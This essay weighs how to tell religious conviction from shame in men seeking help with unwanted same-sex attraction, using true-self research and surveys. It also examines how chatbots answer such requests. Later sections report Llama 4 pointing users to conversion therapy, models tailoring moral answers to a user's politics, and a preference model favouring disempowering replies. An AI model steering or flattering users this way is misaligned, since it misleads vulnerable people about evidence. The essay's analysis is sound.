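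To tell Joseph's conviction from Larry's shame, an observer has to judge how each man relates to his own beliefs and feelings. Research on how people make such judgments gives Joseph good reason to be suspicious of the observer's conclusion.

### Mark Pierpont

In a 2011 newspaper column, the philosopher Joshua Knobe discussed Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who urged gay people to seek a cure for their orientation. Pierpont was himself attracted to men and constantly fought the attraction because he thought it sinful. What would it mean for him to be true to himself?

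The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is my “true self”?*, a blog post about the column, sets out two answers. The public tends to think that Pierpont's urges show who he really is, so he should accept them and give up what his church taught him. Most philosophers have identified people with their deepest values and commitments, so on their view Pierpont is true to himself when he resists his urges.

According to the post, each answer gets something right. Pierpont's faith and his desire are both really his, just as someone can be really shy and also really long for company. The author adds that a true self might contain things nobody values, such as racism. Roy would probably say that about his racial contempt.

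If this is right, Joseph's attraction and his faith are both part of who he is, and he is mistaken to say that the attraction isn't. But most people do choose one part of a person as the real one in such cases. Knobe suspected that when they choose, they are judging which kind of life is worth living.

### Two stories about Mark

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea in three studies. In the third, which Knobe describes in *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*, each participant read one of two stories about a man called Mark.

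In one story, Mark is an evangelical Christian who travels the world preaching that homosexuality is a sin and teaching people how to resist it. He is attracted to men and openly calls this his own struggle. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who travels the world teaching that there is nothing wrong with being gay and helping people overcome their prejudice. He feels disgust toward gay people and openly calls this his own struggle. Participants said whether Mark's *belief* was part of his true self and whether they were liberal or conservative.

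In both stories, Mark's considered belief conflicts with a gut feeling that he disowns. Most participants did not consistently identify his true self with either reflection or feeling. The table shows which part of him each group tended to regard as his true self.

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| The preacher, who condemns homosexuality and is attracted to men | His attraction | His belief |
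| The humanist, who accepts homosexuality and feels disgust | His belief | His disgust |

The preacher is in much the same position as Larry, and the humanist resembles Marcus, who wants to lose his disgust. Each group also attributed the part it rejected to outside influence. As Knobe tells it, liberals thought that Christian teaching had covered up the preacher's real self, while conservatives thought that the humanist had picked up his belief from a politically correct culture.

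Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two of the three studies with 803 Americans. In one, participants read about people who had changed for the better or for the worse. When an alcoholic had stopped drinking, 65 percent attributed the change to the person's true self, compared with 35 percent when someone had become an alcoholic. So people can side with Mimi's wish to quit without hearing anything about her second-order desires.

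The other study was about changes that liberals and conservatives might value differently. Four were in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and four in a conservative direction, including from homosexuality to heterosexuality. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that the person's true self had emerged. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89. Conservatives gave the liberal changes an average of 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63.

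Lee and Feldman measured the effect of politics with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains once variation due to the other effects in the analysis is excluded. It was .35, compared with .04 in the original study of 201 people. Their main comparison left out participants who called themselves independent, which might have exaggerated the divide, but the figure was still .34 when they included everyone on a scale from conservative to liberal. It is hard to say why the effect grew, because they had also replaced the original slider with a 9-point scale and eight years had passed.

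Even so, the divide is only partial. On average, conservatives rated the liberal changes above the middle of the scale, and liberals rated the conservative changes just below it. The averages also combine sexuality with patriotism, religion and monogamy, so they don't show how people judged the change of orientation alone. Lee and Feldman left out the study about Mark, partly because it involves religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, a page that tracks replications of the 2014 paper, lists only their replication, so the result most relevant to Larry still seems to lack a direct one.

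### Explaining a belief away

*When do circumstances excuse?* (Cullen, 2018) used a similar story. Mark is a Christian who is attracted to men and has vowed to stay celibate. After a bad fight with his father, he shares a bottle of wine with his friend Bill, and they have sex. Participants rated eight explanations, some about Mark himself, such as that he is gay, and others about his circumstances, such as that his new friends had influenced him.

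Among the 364 people who passed the comprehension checks, those with more hostile attitudes to gay men preferred the explanations about circumstances (the correlation between acceptance of gay men and preference for those explanations was −.45). More accepting people preferred explanations about Mark himself and were more likely to think the night with Bill showed who Mark truly was.

Cullen also tested whether the two groups simply had different ideas about how orientation works. He told some new participants that Mark was often attracted to men and others that he rarely was. Those who read that he rarely was thought him less likely to sleep with Bill again. But this information affected participants' explanations much less than their attitudes to gay men did. Participants in an Indian sample were less accepting of gay men and favoured explanations about circumstances much more strongly.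 Once Cullen took their attitudes into account, nationality made no detectable difference.

People's attitudes predicted how they explained a woman's abortion, and the same pattern held for a Christian's conversion to Islam. In a further study, when liberals and conservatives explained why someone supported the rival ideology, both emphasized the person's environment and played down personal reasons.

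These findings bear on the most natural explanation of Larry's wish to be straight, that it comes only from how he was raised. That may well be true, but people are quick to explain a belief by upbringing when they disapprove of it, and they probably look less hard for that explanation when they share the belief. Roy's new attitude to race also came from the people around him, and few observers would bring that up. Cullen measured attitudes and didn't change them, so something else may cause both the attitudes and the explanations.

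Talking about Mark's values instead of his true self doesn't avoid the problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels an unwanted pull toward discrimination. In the other, he believes in favoring his own race but sometimes feels an unwanted pull toward equality. People tend to say that the second Jim *values* equality, although he rejects it on reflection, but that the first Jim does not value discrimination. Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing was supposed to depend on what the person himself thinks good, but the ordinary use of "value" apparently also depends on what the speaker thinks good.

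### What if the observer has no opinion?

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, gives a reason to doubt that an observer with no view about homosexuality would be the ideal judge. He describes three versions of a woman called Sandra but reports no data on how people judge them.

The original Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, like Mimi. In a reversed version, Sandra recoils from heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. Knobe expects people to think the recoil comes from her true self, even though she rejects it. To someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with being gay, Larry is like the reversed Sandra, since he wants to get rid of something harmless to please the people around him, but to his pastor he is like the original Sandra.

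The third Sandra is a student choosing between two subjects, which Knobe calls A and B so that nobody will have a view about them. She stays up at night reading about A. Whenever she thinks it over, she concludes she ought to study B, and she wants to stop wanting A. Knobe says most people see the pull toward A as more truly hers.

If he is right, an observer who is neutral about homosexuality will still tend to favor Joseph's attraction over his considered belief. Joseph could fairly complain about this, even though it wouldn't be political bias. He has thought hard about his decision, and the observer would be treating that thinking as the less genuine part of him.

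Joseph's own statement isn't a neutral report either. *The True Self*, a review of this research by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, finds that people regard both their own and other people's true selves as good. So when Joseph says that his faith is who he is, he may partly be expressing his belief that his faith is good. A man who says that he is gay deep down may be doing the same. Joseph could drop the claim about his true self and just say that he wants to live by his faith. He would lose nothing, because he can decide how to live his life without proving which part of him is real.

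Anyone who refuses Larry's request should also avoid basing the refusal on a claim about his true self. The low chance of success and the possible harm are reasons his pastor could accept. The claim that Larry is really a gay man who has picked up a foreign belief will mostly persuade people who already see nothing wrong with being gay. The experiments show that moral views shape judgments about the true self, but they don't show which moral views are correct, so they give no reason to think those people are wrong about homosexuality.

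### Language models as judges

A developer could test an assistant for this bias by giving it both stories about Mark. If the assistant looked for shame behind the preacher's wish but accepted the humanist's wish at face value, it would be relying on a moral view, and the developer could then decide whether to defend that view openly. Researchers have tested language models on many moral questions, though apparently not on this one.

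*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios with those of four models, all much older than today's best. The models' ratings matched people's well on the original scenarios but hardly moved when the researchers changed a few words that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two campaigns alike. A model like this might treat the preacher and the humanist the same simply because it missed the difference. The developer would therefore also have to change something that *should* affect the answer, such as whether Mark's family is threatening him.

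A model can also fit its answer to the user. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models tailor their moral justifications to the political identity a prompt suggests, which researchers call "moral mimicry". It also reports a systematic bias toward Western norms. These tendencies could conflict in Larry's case. If he mentions his congregation, the model might describe his wish as a matter of faith, and if he mentions a gay friend, it might describe the same wish as internalized stigma. Either answer could sound respectful, but it wouldn't depend on what Larry thinks.

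Telling a model to be neutral may not be enough. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence of gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases. A model could endorse the principle that it should respect religious users and still treat Joseph as a man in denial.

### How do people who keep a traditional ethic fare?

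Some observers' assumption that Joseph must be unhappy is poor evidence that his conviction isn't real. According to Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, people are less willing to call someone happy if they disapprove of how she lives, even when they know that she feels good and is satisfied with her life. It is better to ask people who live as Joseph does whether they are happy.

One team has done so with the 4 Options Survey. In *Satisfaction and Health Within Four Sexual Identity Relationship Options*, Lefevor, Beckstead and colleagues (2019) divided 1,782 people who were attracted to their own sex into four groups: single and celibate, single and not celibate, in a same-sex relationship, and in a *mixed-orientation relationship*. A mixed-orientation relationship is one between a man and a woman, at least one of whom is attracted to their own sex. The survey counts people as celibate if they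 are committed to not being sexual with anyone, which excludes those who just haven't met anybody.

*Sexual Minorities who Reject an LGB Identity* (Rosik, Lefevor and Beckstead, 2021) used the survey to examine people who are attracted to their own sex but don't call themselves lesbian, gay or bisexual. The 4 Options Survey's *2017 survey* page summarizes the results. These people were more likely to be celibate or in a heterosexual relationship than those who did call themselves lesbian, gay or bisexual. The researchers had expected them to be in worse health, but found no such differences in depression, anxiety or social flourishing. Those who did use the labels were more satisfied with their lives, though the gap was too small to mean much when the researchers compared it with scores in the general population.

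This is evidence against the assumption that people like Joseph must be miserable. It is weaker evidence of whether they act from conviction, because someone who is ashamed may reject the word "gay" as firmly as someone who has thought about it for years. The average for a group that includes both could look healthy even if the ashamed people were doing badly.

In a 2014 paper on their large survey of Latter-day Saints, Dehlin and colleagues reported that celibate respondents had more depression, lower self-esteem and lower quality of life than sexually active ones. Fifty-one percent of the mixed-orientation marriages in the survey had already ended in divorce.

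The marriages that go well may also be a poor guide for Larry. In Lefevor, Schow and colleagues' (2021) *Domains Related to Four Single/Relationship Options Among Sexual Minorities Raised Conservatively Religious*, people satisfied in mixed-orientation relationships were more often bisexual, while those satisfied in same-sex relationships more often had a strong same-sex orientation. Among the 272 Latter-day Saints in *Sexual Satisfaction and Mental Health in Mixed-Orientation Relationships*, those more attracted to the other sex tended to be more attracted to their partners and less averse to sex with them, which went with greater sexual satisfaction. If a pastor tells Larry about a happily married man from the next congregation, that man may always have been attracted to women too.

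The satisfied people in mixed-orientation relationships were also more religious, cared more about having children, and more often feared disappointing their families. So a satisfied person can have both fear and conviction, and finding some fear in Joseph wouldn't show that he lacks conviction.

None of these samples represents everyone who tries to live this way. Lefevor and colleagues explain in their two-year study of Latter-day Saints that researchers who recruit through LGBTQ+ organizations tend to get younger, more liberal people with a lower opinion of religion, while those who recruit through religious organizations tend to get older, conservative white men. Even their own first round, through groups and podcasts on both sides, reached so few current church members that they had to recruit again.

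People also change groups. If Joseph stays celibate until he is forty, finds it unbearable and marries a man, a later survey will count him among people in same-sex relationships. The celibate group is left with those who could manage celibacy or haven't given it up yet. The surveys show that some people live by a traditional sexual ethic without being especially depressed, but they don't show how a man who starts at twenty-six can expect to feel twenty years later.

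### Two kinds of congruence

The American Psychological Association's 2009 task force on change efforts also had terms for what Joseph and a skeptical therapist might disagree about. It used *telic congruence* for living consistently with one's values and goals, and *organismic congruence* for living with a sense of wholeness in one's felt experience.

The task force observed that some religions give priority to telic congruence (living by one's values), while therapies that affirm gay clients give priority to organismic congruence (living in line with one's experience). A therapist who puts values first would help Joseph live up to his, while one who puts experience first would help him become more aware of what he feels and see what kind of identity develops. The task force didn't think that therapists had to choose between respecting religion and recognizing stigma. Under either approach,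 a therapist can respect a client's faith and notice when other people's contempt is hurting him.

In these terms, Joseph's complaint is that a friend who tells him he is living a lie assumes that only organismic congruence counts as honesty. Joseph may know that he feels less whole than he did with his boyfriend and still think that living against his beliefs would be the greater lie.

But we can't tell from the distinction who is acting from shame. Larry's felt experience includes his disgust as well as his attraction. The humanist Mark feels disgust too, and hardly anyone who accepts homosexuality would tell him that wholeness means acting on that disgust. A therapist who trusts experience needs some way to decide *which* experiences to trust. She could say that disgust often fades when people explore it and attraction usually doesn't. This is fairer than deciding in advance because it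 is partly an empirical claim. But disgust can also last, and a feeling that lasts isn't necessarily a good guide.

### Living by a rule and losing an attraction

Joseph only wants to keep a rule, which is different from wanting the cure Pierpont preached. An observer can tell these wishes apart without deciding whether Joseph's church is right about sex.

Many people live by rules that go against their desires without wanting the desires gone. A vegetarian may love the smell of bacon. A faithful husband may find a colleague attractive, but he would be alarmed if somebody offered to end his attraction to women. Similarly, Joseph doesn't want his attraction to men to move him to act, but he can expect to have it for life. His success depends mostly on what he does, so he has a reasonable chance. Larry wants to stop having the attraction, and hardly anyone who tries to do that succeeds.

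The beliefs behind the two wishes may also differ. Lefevor and colleagues asked Latter-day Saints whether they agreed with statements such as "It is part of my Heavenly Father's plan for me to be LGBTQ" and whether they believed they must have done something wrong before this life to be LGBTQ in it. Someone who accepted the first statement could still believe that God wants him to be celibate, while someone who accepted the second would have a reason to think the attraction itself reflected badly on him, whether or not he acted on it.

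An observer could find out whether a person wants not to act on a desire or not to have it by asking what he counts as a bad day. If Joseph thinks about a man he met at a concert but goes home alone and says his prayers, he has kept his rule. Larry would count the thought itself as a failure. The question matters because both men might ask for the same thing, such as to stay away from a certain neighbor on Friday nights. Joseph would be avoiding a situation, while Larry would be trying to avoid a feeling.

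A wish to abstain from acting on an attraction can come from shame, and a wish to be rid of the attraction can arise without it. Larry might ask for help staying celibate because he thinks he is too disgusting for anyone to love. Joseph might wish the attraction away because he is tired of being tempted, as a man on a diet might wish he didn't like cake. Still, distinguishing the two wishes limits the damage if an observer misjudges someone's motives. A man who stays celibate out of shame may lose years in which he could have been in love, which is a serious loss, but he can stop whenever he changes his mind. If he spends those years trying to change his orientation, he may lose them too and also feel that he failed at something that was never likely to work.

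### Signs of conviction that both sides could accept

An observer has to look for evidence that the person has a conviction alongside the shame, and that it could support the wish if the shame went away. He can't require an absence of shame, because Roy is both ashamed of his contempt and convinced that it is wrong. Nor can he require Joseph's belief to be true, because people sincerely hold false beliefs. To be fair, he should use only signs that he would apply as readily to the humanist as to the preacher.

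One such sign is whether the person applies the belief to matters unrelated to his own trouble. Joseph's church also teaches that unmarried straight people should not have sex. If he would turn down a woman for that reason, and thinks his straight brother should wait for marriage, he is following a general teaching. If Larry doesn't mind that his sister lives with her boyfriend, the teaching probably isn't what makes him sick at the thought of Ted. The humanist's belief in equal respect should make him object when colleagues mock some other group. A conservative pastor could accept this sign, since he would call it hypocrisy to apply a teaching selectively. People are often inconsistent about things they sincerely believe, though, so a single exception proves little.

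An observer could also ask the person to explain why thoughtful people disagree with him. Joseph could describe the case for same-sex marriage in terms its supporters would recognize, because he has read it and once lived by it. That is good evidence that he isn't just repeating what he heard as a boy. But many sincere believers have never read a theologian, just as many sincere liberals couldn't explain Catholic teaching on sex. An observer who held this lack of knowledge against only the believers would again be reading in his own values.

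A conviction should also persist when nothing has happened to frighten the person, and he should describe it in much the same way to his priest and to an old boyfriend. If Larry wants to be straight mainly in the hours after his father has made a joke about gay men, his wish depends on something other than doctrine. Persistence alone isn't enough to show conviction, because shame can last for decades. Some people also have good reasons to speak differently to different audiences, such as a believer who keeps quiet about his faith at a secular workplace or a gay man who keeps quiet about his partner at church.

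A person can be convinced without admitting that he is giving something up. The humanist sees no value in his disgust and will be glad to lose it, and a believer may sincerely think that sex between men has nothing good in it. Joseph does admit a loss when he says that he misses waking up next to someone, and this makes his choice sound considered. Liberal observers would probably like to treat such an admission as a sign of conviction because it selects believers who already agree with them that gay relationships contain something worth having.

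Larry may show signs of conviction about one thing he wants and not about another. Suppose he thinks his sister should marry before she lives with anyone, and can calmly explain why he believes God reserves sex for marriage. But when he talks about being attracted to Ted, he mentions only his father and how sick he feels. A liberal and a conservative could agree that he sincerely believes sex should be reserved for marriage, and that nothing he has said about that belief explains why he needs to stop being attracted to men.

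## What do chatbots and other software do with such requests now?

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the language model behind the AI assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left on political and social topics, and that it wanted this one to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organization, saw the announcement as a warning sign and tried a request much like Larry's.

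### GLAAD's tests of Llama 4

GLAAD's June 2026 report, *Build for Everyone*, includes a short case study of these tests. Jenni Olson, who runs the organization's social media safety program, gave more detail in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. The testers asked for "help with unwanted same-sex attraction". Promoters of conversion therapy use this phrase, but Olson had in mind the people struggling with their orientation who also use it.

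By her account, the first answer was good. It described conversion therapy as harmful, told the user it was okay to be LGBT, and recommended GLAAD and the Trevor Project, a charity for LGBTQ young people. The answers to the second and third prompts pointed to ex-gay organizations. One of these answers included the sentence "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy."

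Llama 4 did warn that the treatment was controversial, according to The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy*, and acknowledged that many professionals criticize it, according to Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends ‘Conversion Therapy’*. But "controversial" understates the problem with a treatment that almost never does what its clients want.

The case study doesn't give the wording of the follow-up prompts or the number of times the testers tried them, so the result is hard to interpret. The model may have offered conversion therapy to a user who asked only for more options and never asked to change, or it may have given in when a user repeated a request to change. Either would be a fault, but a developer would fix them differently.

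News stories also differ about the first prompt. Creative Collaboration's *GLAAD finds AI can encourage homophobia, transphobia* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, describes users asking how to "stop" same-sex attraction, which would be a request to be rid of a desire. In GLAAD's own wording, the user calls the attraction unwanted and asks for help, but doesn't say what the help is for. Larry could say this because he wants to be straight, Joseph because he wants to stay celibate, and someone else because he wants to stop hating himself. An assistant that followed the rule of deference would still have to find out which of these the user wanted.

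Meta does not seem to have responded publicly to the finding. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), which first reported it, quotes only the company's launch announcement, and so does The Advocate. Meta already had a rule for its social networks that, as GLAAD quotes it, bars users from posting content "explicitly providing or offering to provide" services that aim to change people's sexual orientation. GLAAD considers the chatbot's answers a violation of Meta's policies. The rule may cover only people who sell such services and not a chatbot that recommends them, but it would be odd for Meta to ban offers of these services and let its chatbot direct users to them.

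Meta had also said publicly that Llama 4 refused under 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for the previous model. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that he didn't know why a company would advertise this, since refusals are an important part of making a model usable for many people. Still, refusing wouldn't have helped the user in these tests much either. The request raises two questions. An assistant can reasonably present both sides on whether sex between men is wrong, since people disagree about it. But whether attempts to change orientation usually work is a question about evidence, and a balanced answer to it would be misleading.

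### The critics, and newer tests

GLAAD does not claim to be neutral. Its president writes in the report that "neutrality is no longer an option", and most of the report collects other people's research to support recommendations to the industry. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI* complains that GLAAD objects when chatbots repeat views it considers homophobic and wants AI companies to censor such speech. It also complains that several studies in the report have questionable sources. One took a violent statement by the chatbot Replika from anonymous Reddit posts that left out what the user had typed. Another quoted GPT-2, a model from 2019, although the study also found that later models had improved greatly.

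These are fair points about those studies. They don't directly address the Llama 4 result, because GLAAD ran that test itself and published a screenshot. But the complaint about missing prompts applies to it too. One screenshot shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not how often a worried user would have seen one.

The answers also don't show what happens today. Llama 4 is more than a year and a half old, and when Olson discussed the answers with Hendrix in July 2026, she said, "We don't know if it still is." QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026), a newsletter article from November, says that models will call conversion therapy a pseudoscience but also explain why people get it and whom to contact. That sounds as though newer models follow the same pattern as Llama 4, but the article supports the claim with a link to GLAAD's website, so it may only be repeating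 the old finding.

Published tests of how current models handle such requests are hard to find. The closest recent test, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), compared answers to 50 mental health questions in three versions, which described the user as straight, described the user as LGBTQIA+, or left out the user's sexual identity. The researchers found discriminatory treatment, such as stereotyped assumptions, in 2 of the 50 answers to LGBTQIA+ users and in none of the others. One answer to an LGBTQIA+ user was incomplete.

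In the study's strangest result, a user who had disclosed no identity asked about hearing voices and about medication. The model made an assumption about the user's sexual identity and wrote about that instead. An assistant that did this regularly would be bad for Andre, who needs help with compulsive use of hookup apps as well as with his shame, and worse for someone who may be psychotic. None of the 50 questions seems to have been a request to change orientation, so we can't tell from the study how a model would treat Larry.

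A user can also come across material from supporters of conversion therapy without asking about it. Just Tech's *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* describes an AI summary in Google Search that cited the American College of Pediatricians alongside journals and government agencies. The group, whose name sounds like that of a mainstream medical body, promotes conversion therapy for gay and transgender children. The search was about the long-term effects of gender transition, so this example too shows only that such sources can reach users.

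### What the developers' rules ask for

Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, which give some idea of how a model should respond to Larry's message. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, whether reliance on the model is acceptable depends on whether users would endorse it on reflection. Claude should also respect a user's right "to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". When someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and "generally err on the side of their autonomy".

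Taken alone, that passage favors helping Larry, because blocking a neighbor's number is legal and Larry is the person most likely to suffer from it. Davison would deny, however, that the plan is dangerous only to Larry. The constitution also says that Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and it lists enabling unhealthy patterns as bad for people. A model could therefore cite one passage for making Larry's plan and another for declining. In either case it would have to avoid lecturing him, since the constitution treats moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful.

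OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells the assistant in its 2025 versions never to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and it counts concealing relevant facts as steering. It also rules out sycophancy, on the grounds that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Under these rules, a model could not hide the poor record of change efforts from Larry to keep him happy, or try to talk him out of his religion. The rules give less guidance on what to do if Larry hears the evidence and still wants his evenings planned.

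Neither document appears to discuss a user who wants to change his sexual orientation. The developers leave the model to apply general principles, which conflict in this case. Two models that both follow the rules could therefore treat Larry differently.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to measure how often real conversations threaten people's own judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude while keeping users' messages private. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that any of three things is true:

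- The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
- The person's value judgments are "inauthentic to their values".
- The person's actions are misaligned with those values.

In the paper, "values" means deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. In its example, a person who cares about a forest is deciding whether to support a project that would clear it. An assistant could distort her beliefs by misleading her into thinking the area is scrubland. Or it could pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking economic needs should come first. She would then have the facts right but make a judgment that isn't really hers.

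An outsider can rarely see what someone values, so the researchers measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For value judgments, they looked for conversations in which users handed moral questions to the assistant. Some replies declared a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about.

A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe distortion of value judgments was even rarer. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would include a message like Larry's. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

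Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that scores possible answers during training. Its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Some users later regretted what they had done, including people who wrote things like "it wasn't me" after sending messages written by the assistant.

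This is a good reason not to judge an assistant's treatment of Larry by whether he is pleased with it. He might well give a thumbs-up the night he gets a plan for avoiding Ted. His opinion after five years of avoiding men would be more informative, but the researchers could see only single conversations.

The study can't show how often shame motivates a request, because its definition concerns how the conversation itself affects a person's judgment. Suppose Larry asks for his plan and an assistant writes it. He made the value judgment himself years earlier, with help from his parents and pastor, and he doesn't delegate it to the assistant, so the study might well not count his case. If the assistant told him that gay men always end up alone, it would be distorting his beliefs, and the study should count that.

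Suppose Larry asks whether it is wrong to be attracted to men and accepts whatever the assistant tells him. The researchers would count this as handing over moral judgment, whether the answer was yes or no. They warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned". Their measure is therefore better at detecting an assistant that preaches to Larry, from either side, than one that obeys a wish he got from other people. They also think each person has to discover his own values, so Larry could find out that his wish isn't one of them. But until he does, his transcript looks much the same as that of a man with a settled conviction.

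### Apps that report on the user

Some churches recommend software that comes much closer to pure deference. A person who wants to stop watching pornography installs an accountability app, which monitors what appears on his phone or computer and sends reports to someone he trusts, such as a spouse, friend or pastor. The best known is Covenant Eyes, which takes screenshots and scans them for sexual images. The app enforces the wish he stated when he installed it, even if he later wants to watch pornography.

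The journalist Dhruv Mehrotra investigated these apps for Wired in *The Ungodly Surveillance of Anti-Porn 'Shameware' Apps* (2022). One former user, Grant Hao-Wei Lin, had come out as gay to a leader of his church, who asked him to install Covenant Eyes. Within weeks the leader was emailing him about what he had looked at, and one message was about a search for "#gay". Mehrotra also found that another app, Accountable2You, flagged material for containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

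It is unclear whose wish the software was serving in Lin's case, since the idea came from the church leader. But the design would cause problems even for someone who chose it freely. Larry might one day want to read about men who stayed in their churches after coming out. That could change his mind, but he would know that his pastor might see what he had read by morning, and the risk could keep him from looking up evidence against his own wish.

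The app could cause problems for Joseph too. He wants to avoid pornography, and a friend who shares his faith could reasonably help him do that. But if the app flags an article by a gay theologian, it penalizes him for reading that helps him think his conviction through.

The phone limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment also bound people to an earlier decision, but nobody else received a report. Victor, who keeps reinstalling his betting apps, might benefit from a block like that and might even want his wife to see his bank statements. But for Larry, a report to his family or his church could cause the harm he was trying to prevent.

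### Feeds that follow behavior

Video feeds, by contrast, usually follow what people watch rather than what they say they want. As a result, some people have been shown content that matched their orientation before they had admitted it to themselves. In *TikTok's algorithms knew I was bi before I did* (2021), the Mashable writer Jess Joho described this happening to her and spoke to others with similar stories. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, wrote in *How did Netflix know I was gay before I did?* (2023) that Netflix was recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters while she still had a boyfriend, months before she realized she was bisexual.

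These accounts come from people who were glad to find out. They are a selected group, because someone who sees a few videos about gay couples and scrolls past has little reason to write an essay about it. The accounts therefore show that a feed can be right about someone's sexuality before that person realizes it, but they don't show how often feeds are wrong.

A feed can have this effect just by predicting what will keep a person watching, without recognizing anyone's orientation. Larry might linger over a video of two men cooking dinner because he longs for that life, and watch every sermon on the sin of homosexuality to the end because he is frightened. A feed that follows his behavior could give him more of both, and the sermons may well hold his attention longer. The design that helped House understand herself could then deepen Larry's shame.

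Larry also doesn't get to choose when he finds out, or who else does. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* warns that AI systems can infer that someone is LGBTQIA+ from search history, behavior and social connections, even if the person has never disclosed it. More than 60 countries criminalize same-sex relationships, and a government that obtained such data could use it to find people. If Larry's father sees the recommendations on the family tablet, he may learn about his son's attraction to men before Larry has decided what he thinks of it.

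## What could an assistant do instead of deferring?

Accountability apps enforce the wish a user stated when he installed them, and video feeds show him more of what he already watches. An AI assistant could copy either approach. It could also act on what the user would want if he knew the facts and had nothing to fear, or help with his distress and leave open what he ends up wanting. The table shows what each policy would mean for Larry and for Victor, the man who has lost $9,000 on betting apps.

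| Policy | Larry | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the stated wish | Block Ted's number, plan his evenings, send the morning reminders | Block the betting sites |
| Follow behavior | Give him more of whatever holds his attention, including sermons that frighten him | Show him betting offers |
| Act on what he would want with full information and safety | Guess what that is, and perhaps push him toward Ted | Block the betting sites |
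| Help with the distress and leave the outcome open | Give him the evidence, ask what he fears and believes, help him stay safe | Talk about his debts and his marriage while he goes on betting |

Victor is happy with an assistant that obeys him, at least until Wednesday, when he asks it to remove the block. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty with a woman called Alice. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Deferring to her higher-order wishes favors the earlier request only if she still has the wish behind it, and she may have given that wish up.

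An assistant that went by Alice's behavior would order the food. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It supports her bad habits and she ends up content, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

Carroll and colleagues call the third policy "privileged reward", because the designer picks one version of the person's preferences as the correct one and serves it throughout. They see nothing wrong with this if the designer picks well, but they think that is hard in complex settings. Even a correct guess about what Larry would want under better conditions could hurt him. Perhaps he would want to go out with Ted if he were informed and had kind parents. But his real parents may throw him out, so an assistant that arranged for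 him to meet Ted on Friday would be acting on a preference that assumes a safety he doesn't have.

Under the fourth policy, the assistant can help Larry before it knows whether his wish would last, because he is miserable either way. The policy is weaker for Victor, who could lose another thousand dollars while discussing gambling with the assistant.

### The therapists' model

Therapists already have a version of the fourth policy. In 2009, an American Psychological Association task force recommended that therapists accept and support clients like Larry, assess their whole situation, and help them cope and find social support. Clients could then explore their identity without the therapist deciding the outcome in advance.

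*Sexual identity therapy* (Throckmorton and Yarhouse, 2008) sets out a more detailed procedure for clients whose attractions conflict with their values. It begins with an assessment, in which the therapist accepts the client's account of himself and asks why he has come. He may have come because of informed beliefs about sex between men, or because his wife or church gave him an ultimatum. The therapist should be open to the possibility that accepting a gay identity would endanger other things the client needs, or that it would leave him with the least conflict.

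The next phase is what Throckmorton and Yarhouse call advanced informed consent. The therapist explains that no major mental health organization considers same-sex attraction an illness, and describes the available kinds of help and the evidence for each. Clients often ask what caused their attraction, and Throckmorton and Yarhouse find it useful to ask whether the answer would change what the client wants to do. This phase can take several sessions, and some clients are satisfied by the end of it. That is encouraging for anyone designing an assistant, because a language model can also explain evidence and ask questions.

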